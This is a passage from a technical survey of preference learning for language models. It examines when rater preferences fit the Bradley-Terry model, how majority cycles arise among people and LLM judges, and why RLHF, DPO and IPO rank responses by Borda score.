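Passing the test also does not show that the reward measures quality. If raters are equally attentive to every pair but give a fixed bonus to responses in a familiar format, the log-odds still add up exactly. The fitted reward then includes the bonus and can rank a worse response above a better one.

### When raters have different rewards

Zeng and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry from a rater who perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise is independent for each response and follows a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. If all raters share the same rewards, their pooled preferences also follow Bradley-Terry.

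Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, instead let each rater follow Bradley-Terry with different rewards. The pooled preferences then may not follow Bradley-Terry, even if all raters rank the responses in the same order. Suppose half the raters give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, while the other half are more decisive and give them 8, 4 and 0. As a group, they prefer A to B 85.7% of the time, and B to C equally often. From these figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that they prefer A to C 97.3% of the time, but the true figure is 94.0%.

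When raters disagree about the order, even weak transitivity can fail, as it does in the three-rater cycle, where each majority is a different pair of raters. Such a cycle could occur if the first rater cares most about brevity, the second about accuracy and the third about tone, and each quality puts the responses in a different order.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with numerical scores. Three raters give the first response 2, 4 and 9; the second 1, 6 and 8; and the third 3, 5 and 7. Two of the three raters prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Yet each response averages 5, so a developer who could see the scores would call it a three-way tie. The comparisons don't show this because they record only which score is higher, not by how much.

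Random noise weakens such a cycle but doesn't remove it. If each rater in the three-rater cycle follows Bradley-Terry with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in their own order of preference, the majorities shrink from 66.7% to 52.7% but still form a cycle.

A group can also fit Bradley-Terry perfectly when its members disagree widely, so a good fit is not evidence that raters agree. Suppose that A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Each rater's favourite is a random draw with probabilities proportional to these weights, and the second choice is a similar draw from the other two responses. This is the Plackett-Luce model. All six rankings occur, and one rater in 15 ranks C over B over A. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* proves that, in general, the probability that one response ranks above another under this model is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights.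 This is Bradley-Terry, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. In this example, p(A ≻ B) is 0.6, p(B ≻ C) is 0.67 and p(A ≻ C) is 0.75, the values in the Bradley-Terry row of the table.

### Preferred and rejected responses drawn independently

These conditions all concern how raters choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the finished dataset. They prove that Bradley-Terry holds if, for any given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋.

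Suppose that a strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a weak model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A developer draws one response from each model and always labels the strong model's response as preferred. A record in which A beats B has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and one in which B beats A has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A therefore wins 71% of the records that contain both. In general, the odds of y beating y' are

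p₊(y) p₋(y') / (p₊(y') p₋(y)),

which is Bradley-Terry with the reward r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

The winner and the loser must be independent after the rater has chosen between them. Drawing the two responses independently beforehand is not enough. The five-rater group's choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model however a developer draws the pairs, provided that all three kinds of pair occur.

The converse of the theorem is weaker. If the preference probabilities follow Bradley-Terry, some process with independent winners and losers could have produced them, but the actual data may have come from a different one. For example, suppose a dataset pairs B with A and with C but never pairs A with C. These pairs form no loops, so Bradley-Terry can fit any mixed verdicts. But the winners and losers are not independent, because whenever A wins, the loser must be B.

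Developers often create synthetic preference data with a "good" generator and a "bad" one. If the two generators work independently and can both produce the same responses, the data will follow Bradley-Terry by design. A close fit is therefore no evidence that human preferences would follow it. The reward reflects how much more likely the good generator is to write a response than the bad generator is. If the bad generator tends to write longer answers, the reward will penalise length even if nobody dislikes long answers.

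Some developers instead create the preferred response by editing the rejected one, so the two are closely related. Pukdee and colleagues take this as a sign that Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model. In the simplest case, the edited version is always preferred to the original, so the preference probability is 1, which Bradley-Terry cannot produce with finite rewards. The researchers add that independence may be hard to test on real responses, which vary in many ways.

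### Matching the majority's verdicts

A reward that got only the direction of each preference right could still be useful. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say a reward captures a group's preferences if r(y) > r(y') whenever more than half of the group prefers y to y'. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

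A cycle rules out such a reward because the reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others. A developer can give that response the highest score, remove it and repeat with the rest.

Checking sets of three is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

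Matching every majority verdict is much easier than satisfying Bradley-Terry. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C match every majority in the five-rater group, although that group fails even strong transitivity. The negative half of the theorem is stronger because the requirement is so weak. If the majorities form a cycle, no reward can meet it. But the absence of a cycle is no evidence for Bradley-Terry, and it doesn't guarantee that RLHF will find a reward that matches the majorities. For the five-rater group, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A, even though a majority prefers A.

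One response can also be clearly best even when preferences among the others form a cycle. In one of Liu, Long and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth beats each of them with majorities between 51% and 53%. No reward function can match all six majority preferences, but many rank the fourth response first.

### The chance of a cycle as responses multiply

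Liu, Long and colleagues also calculate how likely cycles are. They first assume that each rater independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, which is known in voting theory as impartial culture. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the probability is 5.6%.

The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate sets of three. Under impartial culture, the rankings within each set are independent of those in the others, so the chance that none of the ten sets has a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%. The chance of at least one cycle among the 30 responses is therefore at least 43%, since other sets of three could also contain one. With 300 responses, it is above 99%. For any number of raters above two, the chance that no cycle exists shrinks exponentially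 as the number of responses grows.

Liu, Long and colleagues extend this result to what they call the Luce model, in which each rater draws a ranking by the weighted procedure described above for A, B and C. Better responses can have higher weights, but the weights must stay between two fixed positive limits. In the theorem, the number of responses grows while the number of raters stays fixed, although Dong and colleagues cite it as a result about a growing pool of raters.

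This difference matters because rankings of this kind produce preference probabilities that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The wider population in the model therefore passes every loop test and, if the weights differ, has no majority cycles. Cycles appear only because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters produces a cycle one time in 30, but a panel of 101 does so less than one time in 1,000. The theorem shows that no reward is likely to match every majority verdict of a fixed panel across a huge number of responses, but not that a reward fails to represent the population the panel came from. A developer who wants to satisfy the particular people on the panel has more reason to worry than one who uses them as a sample.

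Independent rankings are also a poor description of how people judge text. The Luce model is equivalent to each rater giving every response a separate random score. A rater who loves one answer could therefore put a copy that differs by one comma near the bottom of the ranking. Real raters have tastes that apply to many responses, and this can prevent cycles in the majority's preferences. Suppose answers differ only in length and each rater prefers whichever is closer to their own ideal length. With an odd number of raters, the majority always agrees with the rater whose ideal length is the median, so its preferences never cycle. Cycles can return when raters weigh several qualities, as in the example of brevity, accuracy and tone.

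The limits on the weights are restrictive too. If the highest weight is nine times the lowest, at most 90% of the population can prefer one response to another, however bad the other is. But a language model can write many answers of similar quality, and the argument could apply to those alone. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, under impartial culture, cycles become much more likely when every contest is nearly tied. Cycles among such answers may matter little in practice, because choosing any of them would disappoint about the same number of people.

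Liu, Long and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption. If a small enough minority of raters, such as one in five, hold arbitrary rankings unrelated to those of the rest, the chance that any response beats all the others still tends to zero. If no response beats all the others and there are no ties, there must be a cycle. But the remaining raters must still follow the Luce model, so the result doesn't allow for tastes that most raters share.

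Majority cycles can be rarer or more common in other populations than under impartial culture. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) describes how populations are classified as "similar" if they are more likely to have a Condorcet winner than under impartial culture, and "antagonistic" if less likely. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites a summary of 37 empirical studies that found majority cycles possible but probably not widespread.

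## How far real raters depart from these assumptions

The best evidence on whether one person's preferences form cycles comes from experiments in which psychologists asked people to choose between the same gambles many times. Preference datasets for language models rarely repeat a question, so they reveal more about disagreement between raters than about any one rater.

### One person choosing repeatedly

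In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles rather than estimate how common they are. He designed five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less but won slightly more often, ending with e, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will pick the higher payoff between neighbours, but will notice the larger difference between a and e and pick e, which has the higher expected value. These choices form a cycle, with a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a.

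Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose choices showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each judged every pair 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity (the condition that majority choices do not form a cycle), and a statistical test rejected the condition for five of them. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

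Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute both the statistics and the interpretation. They point out that a 1985 reanalysis using the correct distribution for the test found only one of Tversky's violations significant. They also argue that a person can produce a majority cycle without ever having cyclic preferences. Their example is an academic who teaches in three different buildings during the week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Her choices form the same cycle as those of the three raters, with days of the week in place of raters.

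A person who always has some ranking in mind, though not always the same one, must satisfy

p(A ≻ B) + p(B ≻ C) − p(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

for any three options, because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. For the academic, the sum is exactly 1. For Tversky's first participant, it is 1.15 for gambles a, d and e, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain the excess. By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants departed significantly from shifting but consistent rankings.

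Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students, no screening and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 datasets, two violated the condition significantly, and both came from the same student. A test at the 5% level would produce about that many false alarms. In simulations, the test detected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen violations, though it may do worse on mild ones. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the method assumes a person draws a ranking at random for each choice.

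Other researchers have found evidence of real cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (*Predictably intransitive preferences*, 2018) designed lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. Ranyard and Taylor (*Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*) reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

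Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to distinguish genuine preference cycles from those caused by noise. People tend to be slower and less consistent when a choice is hard, so a cycle caused by noise should usually include a slow choice. In two existing gambling datasets, participants' majority choices cycled in 20.6% and 15.4% of the possible cases on average. In 54% and 90% of those cycles, respectively, every choice was faster than the participant's median.

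The paper's stricter test compares the full distributions of response times. Under this test, x is truly preferred to y only if, by every possible deadline, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. One participant's cycle, with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, passed the test as real, while another's, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, did not. The conclusion depends on the assumption that response times fall as preferences get stronger, in the same way for every pair.

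A reward model learns from choices pooled over time, so whether a person ever holds cyclic preferences at a single moment matters less for preference training. No reward can match the majority choices of the academic with three classrooms. The results of Regenwetter and colleagues therefore support the view that individual people are consistent, but they are not evidence for Bradley-Terry.

### Why counting cycles is not enough

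Suppose that raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and that a different rater judges each pair once. The three verdicts will form a cycle 12.7% of the time. If all three rewards are equal, the figure is 25%. The underlying preference probabilities don't form a cycle in either case.

Cycles are evidence against Bradley-Terry when one direction is more common than the other, because the model makes both equally likely (the loop test from the previous section). In the three-rater example, independent judgements form a cycle 33% of the time, and one direction is eight times as common as the other. Detecting such an imbalance requires many judgements on the same three responses.

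Simply counting cyclic triples can be misleading, as the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues shows. They divided each student's choices into 20 rounds and counted the cyclic triples across them. One student had 49 with one set of gambles, yet the overall choice frequencies fitted the model of shifting but consistent rankings perfectly. Another student had only 29, but the frequencies violated the model significantly. Taking the majority over a few repetitions doesn't fully solve the problem, because nearly even preferences often produce false majority cycles in small samples.

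### Agreement between raters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released and analysed the individual judgements behind two public datasets to study disagreement between raters. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the response with the higher score as the preferred one.

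A pair is "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters on both sides had a significant preference in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so its raters appear to agree more than they did.

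Zhang and colleagues also examined samples of diverging pairs and labelled the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
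| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from mistakes by raters. The table supports this only indirectly. They inferred the causes from the responses, and a difference in length between two responses doesn't show that length decided anyone's choice. They also had no repeat judgements to show whether raters would make the same choices again. But the table does suggest that much of the disagreement is about style, where raters can disagree without either being wrong.

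Raters within a dataset also differ in reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for each rater in the same two datasets. The mean was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. Individual scores in HelpSteer2 ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate.

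### The same rater, later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rare test of whether raters of language-model responses repeat their choices. In the main study, 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information about the rater. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

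When participants judged the same pair of responses again, they preferred the same one in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If the probability of choosing the favored response were fixed and the same for every comparison, 68% agreement would mean that each person chose it 80% of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 10 percentage points. Participants could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a change, so a forced choice might have produced more agreement.

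The rate is close to the 72.6% agreement between different InstructGPT contractors. The two tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly, but their closeness shows why disagreement between two raters is not, by itself, evidence that they want different things.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated responses from language models, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers found pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and they called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistency in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. Some of the PluriHarms differences may be justified, because the researchers themselves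 considered one prompt more harmful than the other in 392 of the 673 pairs.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. This fits the overall figure of 19.9% only if most pairs came from a few consistent raters, or if the median leaves out raters with no inconsistencies.

One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for instructions on overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Among PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

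These figures probably overstate how inconsistent pairwise choices are, because a rater who scores both responses higher on another day may still prefer the same one. But in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise around a shared average. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove that difference.

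### What one label per pair leaves out

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person rarely judges the same response twice in the more widely used RLHF datasets. Many preference datasets contain only one judgement for each pair. If each prompt also has only one pair, there are no loops of compared pairs, so even a large dataset of this kind can't show whether raters follow Bradley-Terry.

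Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts, each with three responses whose preference probabilities match the three-rater cycle. For each prompt, the developer shows one rater one randomly chosen pair. A reward difference of 0.69 reproduces the two-thirds majority for any single pair, and the developer could not detect the cycle from the data.

Having more raters per pair only makes the estimated preference probabilities more precise. For an evenly divided pair, the standard error is 0.25 with four raters, as in MultiPref, and 0.05 with 100.

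A reward model's accuracy on new prompts doesn't show how far raters depart from these assumptions. If a model predicts 70% of choices correctly, the raters may be too inconsistent for any model to do better, the model may have learned a poor reward, or the raters' preferences may be impossible to represent with a single score.

### AI judges

AI judges can easily repeat comparisons, so researchers know more about their cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from three models to each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its verdict probabilities across these comparisons. The cycles they found are therefore among estimated preference probabilities, which makes them stronger evidence than cycles among single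 verdicts.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences cycled on 4.0% of instructions when the three models it judged differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences cycled on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models it judged.

Position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, is part of the explanation. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences reversed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. It produced cycles more often when its position bias was stronger, but some cycles remained even on instructions where the order never changed its preference.

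Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of each pair produced 17% to 44% fewer preference cycles for GPT-4-Turbo than showing each pair once in a random order, but slightly more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When a judge contradicts itself after a swap, the average ends up near 0.5, where a small error can reverse the apparent preference. Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict reduced position bias but increased cycles. Allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles, and a checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly.

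*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured violations of transitivity for later judges, using answers to questions that call for a long response.

| Judge | Material | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval instructions | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval instructions | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form questions | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long-form questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long-form questions | 15.3% |

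*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises several such studies and concludes that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and are more frequent with weaker judges. The table shows that a newer judge is not always more consistent, since GPT-4o is older than Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5. Much stronger models have since replaced all five judges, so these rates may not apply to the judges developers use now.

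The rates also depend heavily on which responses a study compares. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are ubiquitous when the options are nearly equal. As preference training improves a model, its responses to a prompt may become closer in quality, so the same judge could produce more cycles.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices much as Regenwetter and colleagues explain them in people. A model may choose according to several rankings, each consistent, and a cycle appears when researchers combine the choices. As with people, the individual choices would then be more coherent than the combined data, which would still not fit a single reward.

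### Direct tests of fit

Bradley-Terry can also be tested by how well it predicts one comparison from others. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's answers win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Xu and colleagues observed a rate of 72%.

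Preferences averaged over instructions showed no majority cycles across 20 models, even though cycles occurred on individual instructions. Bradley-Terry can therefore summarize well which model is better overall while misrepresenting preferences between answers to a particular prompt, which are the preferences that preference training depends on.

The cycle rates also limit how much accuracy a general preference model, which takes both responses as input, could gain over the best possible reward. Suppose each prompt has three responses and the aim is to predict which response in each pair the judge favours. A single score can match all three of the judge's preferences unless they form a cycle, in which case it can match only two. A perfect preference model would therefore improve accuracy by a third of the cycle rate, which is 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points for GPT-4-Turbo, 1.6 for GPT-4o,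 5.1 for Gemini-2.5 and about 7 to 8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A preference model's gain in accuracy can be larger over a reward fitted by the usual Bradley-Terry loss than over the best possible reward, because the fitted reward may not be the best one. In the five-rater group, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward predicts 66.7% of individual judgements correctly, while a preference model that learned the true probabilities would predict 73.3%.

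*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how hard it is to isolate this effect in real people's choices. The researchers trained a small model to predict a user's choice from 12 features that compare the two responses, such as relevance to the user's stored information. They kept only the 291 comparisons with a clear preference and tested the model on participants it had not been trained on. The model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly, while existing reward models, which scored each response separately, averaged 58.8%.

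Only the new model had learned from judgements collected for this task, so its gain of 14 percentage points does not measure how badly Bradley-Terry fails. An AI judge that saw both responses but had no such training reached 59.6%, less than one point above the reward models. Seeing both responses together seems to have helped much less than training on relevant judgements, although the judge and the reward models also differed in other ways. A controlled test would train a reward model and a preference model from the same starting point, on the same comparisons.

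Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models' predictions reflect disagreement among raters. They trained Bradley-Terry models with 8 billion parameters on the majority labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using a separate model for each dataset, and tested them on 500 new pairs. When raters agreed on a winner, the average win probability for the response the model scored higher was 0.79 on MultiPref and 0.75 on HelpSteer2. When most raters called the pair a tie, the averages were still 0.66 and 0.67. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label lowered the averages for tied pairs to 0.58 and 0.63. Because the measure always uses the higher-scored response, any prediction error on tied pairs pushes the average above 0.5.

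A second type of reward model, trained to predict the HelpSteer2 scores directly, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. The gap was 1.34 points when raters on both sides had a significant preference.

A reward model that gives each response a single score can avoid this overconfidence by giving the two responses nearly equal rewards. But equal rewards can't distinguish a pair that everyone considers a tie from one that splits raters into two groups with strong opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues tried reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. These did better than standard reward models at telling pairs that divide raters from pairs they agree on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

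## What reward-based training produces when no score fits

A Bradley-Terry fit gives every response a reward even when no rewards can reproduce the raters' preferences. If the pairs are independent draws from μ, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against responses sampled from μ. RLHF and DPO therefore favour the response with the highest average, even if a majority prefers another response to it.

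### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda score

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, like DPO, training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss minimises the KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities. The loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Suppose the reward model can give each response any number, so that any remaining error comes from the raters' preferences and not from the network.

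With independent draws, a pair appears in proportion to μ(y) × μ(y'). Raising r(y) slightly then changes the loss in proportion to

Σ μ(y') [σ(r(y) − r(y')) − p(y ≻ y')], summing over all responses y'.

At the minimum this sum is zero for every y, so

p(y ≻ μ) = Σ μ(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')).

The left side is the response's true Borda score, and the right side is the Borda score that the fitted rewards predict. The fit therefore matches every response's average, even if it mispredicts every pair. The right side is also the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

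*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for uniformly sampled pairs. The proof adds a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite when raters are unanimous and leaves the order unchanged. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and to any μ, showing that the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) ranks the responses by Borda score. IPO uses the Borda score itself as its reward. With a uniform reference policy, the exact optima of RLHF, DPO and IPO therefore rank the responses in the same order and differ only in how far apart they put them.

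Other losses in the GPO family need not give this order. The derivation works because the slopes of the logistic loss at z and −z add up to −1 for every z. The sum is also constant for the squared loss, at −4, but for the hinge loss it changes at z = 1, which is why the hinge loss could tie A and B in the five-rater group.

The result also requires that pairs be independent draws or, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) states it, that every pair be compared equally often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, nobody compares A with C, and nine in ten of B's comparisons are with C. B then wins 85% of its comparisons, while A wins only 60%. A Bradley-Terry fit still ranks A first because it reproduces both preference probabilities exactly and so accounts for B's weaker opposition.

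Borda scores estimated from limited data also contain error. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds this error for n raters who each judge d pairs. The bound shrinks as n grows, but its main term stops shrinking as d grows once d reaches 1/m², where m is the sampling probability of the rarest response. With three equally common responses, only adding raters reduces this term after nine comparisons per rater.

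### The two running examples

In the five-rater group with uniform μ, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, which gives the same ranking as the Borda scores.

| Preference | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| C over A | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The fitted model underestimates the probabilities that raters prefer A over B, B over C and C over A by 0.18 each. Each response's predicted win rate is therefore too low against one opponent and too high by the same amount against the other, so its average is correct. The error on A against B matters most here, because the model predicts that a majority prefers B when three in five raters prefer A.

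Optimising the policy then magnifies this error. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, RLHF and DPO answer B 95.5% of the time and A 4.5%. IPO ranks the responses in the same order but answers A 33.1% of the time. The difference in spacing in this example is almost entirely a matter of scale, because IPO with τ = 0.022 would give nearly the same policy as RLHF with τ = 0.1. A more varied policy from IPO at the same τ therefore does not show that it has aggregated the preferences differently.

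In the three-rater cycle with uniform μ, the fitted rewards are all equal, so RLHF and DPO return the reference policy at any τ, as IPO does. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, although two of the three raters prefer the same response in each.

### How the sampled responses change the winner

Under any μ, B's Borda score in the five-rater group exceeds A's by

0.5 μ(C) − 0.1.

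A overtakes B only if C makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses. B's advantage comes from its unanimous win over C, which counts for less when C is sampled less often, so the winner can change even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

The cycle is equally sensitive to how often each response is sampled. If C makes up half the samples and A and B a quarter each, B has the highest Borda score, 0.542, although two in three raters prefer A to B. Sampling C more often raises B's score because B beats C. The table gives the exact optima at τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy.

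| Raters | Sampling distribution μ | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1/3 each | RLHF, DPO | 0.045 | 0.955 | below 0.001 |
| Five | 1/3 each | IPO | 0.331 | 0.646 | 0.023 |
| Five | A 0.45, B 0.45, C 0.10 | RLHF, DPO | 0.89 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| Five | A 0.45, B 0.45, C 0.10 | IPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Three | 1/3 each | All three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three | A 0.25, B 0.25, C 0.50 | RLHF, DPO | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
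| Three | A 0.25, B 0.25, C 0.50 | IPO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Reducing C's share of μ from a third to a tenth raises the probability of A under RLHF from 4.5% to 89%. If the raters' preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, this change would make no difference.

Chen, He and colleagues prove general limits of this kind for IPO. No fixed μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one. For any one such set, some μ does, and the proof uses a μ that favours the preferred responses. For any number of responses above two, there are preferences with no majority cycle for which the choice of μ can put the majority's best response in any position except last. There are also preferences whose majority order no μ can reproduce. All these results are about order, so they also apply to RLHF and DPO when the reference is uniform and the fitted rewards are finite.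 IPO reproduces the majority order for every μ if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which the five-rater group's do not.

Online training changes μ even if the developer doesn't choose to change it. In the five-rater group, uniform sampling leads IPO to a policy that answers C only 2% of the time. If the developer draws the next round of pairs from that policy and keeps the original reference, C falls below the 20% threshold and A comes first. IPO then answers A 70% of the time, and RLHF, following the same procedure with its own policy, does so 98% of the time. Both methods favour the Condorcet winner after the second round here, but training on the model's own responses can be unstable. Chen, He and colleagues prove that cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate if each round makes large updates and relies mostly on the current policy's responses. Strongly transitive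 preferences can instead drive the policy towards a single response.

### A four-response example from the IPO paper

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a four-response example in which, they say, DPO and IPO choose different responses at τ = 0.1. The first four columns of numbers are the preference probabilities from their paper. The last two are row averages, assuming μ is uniform.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Borda score | Mean log-odds |
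|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 0.60 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | −1.15 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.27 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.82 |

The first three responses form a majority cycle, and y4 beats each of them with a 75% majority. According to the paper, IPO picks y4, while DPO picks y1 because y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99. The claim about DPO does not follow from the printed numbers. Every preference probability between two different responses lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a finite Bradley-Terry fit exists. By the paper's Proposition 4, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with that fit, and the fit ranks y4 first because y4 has the highest Borda score.

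The paper's explanation fits ΨPO with log-odds better, since that objective can give a single near-certain win a great deal of weight. But even the mean log-odds favour y4 when y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99. At 0.999, the mean log-odds of y1 would rise to 1.18 and y1 would win under that objective. The Bradley-Terry fit would still choose y4, because even beating y2 every time would raise y1's Borda score only to 0.5. With the printed numbers, DPO's exact optimum would favour y1 only if y2 made up more than half of the sampled responses.

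The example therefore shows that DPO differs from the log-odds objective, but not that DPO and IPO would choose different responses.

### Hidden context and average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied or a passing mood. Rewards fitted to such judgements rank responses by Borda score. This ranking can differ from the one produced by averaging each response's reward across raters, which would be a natural way to combine their judgements.

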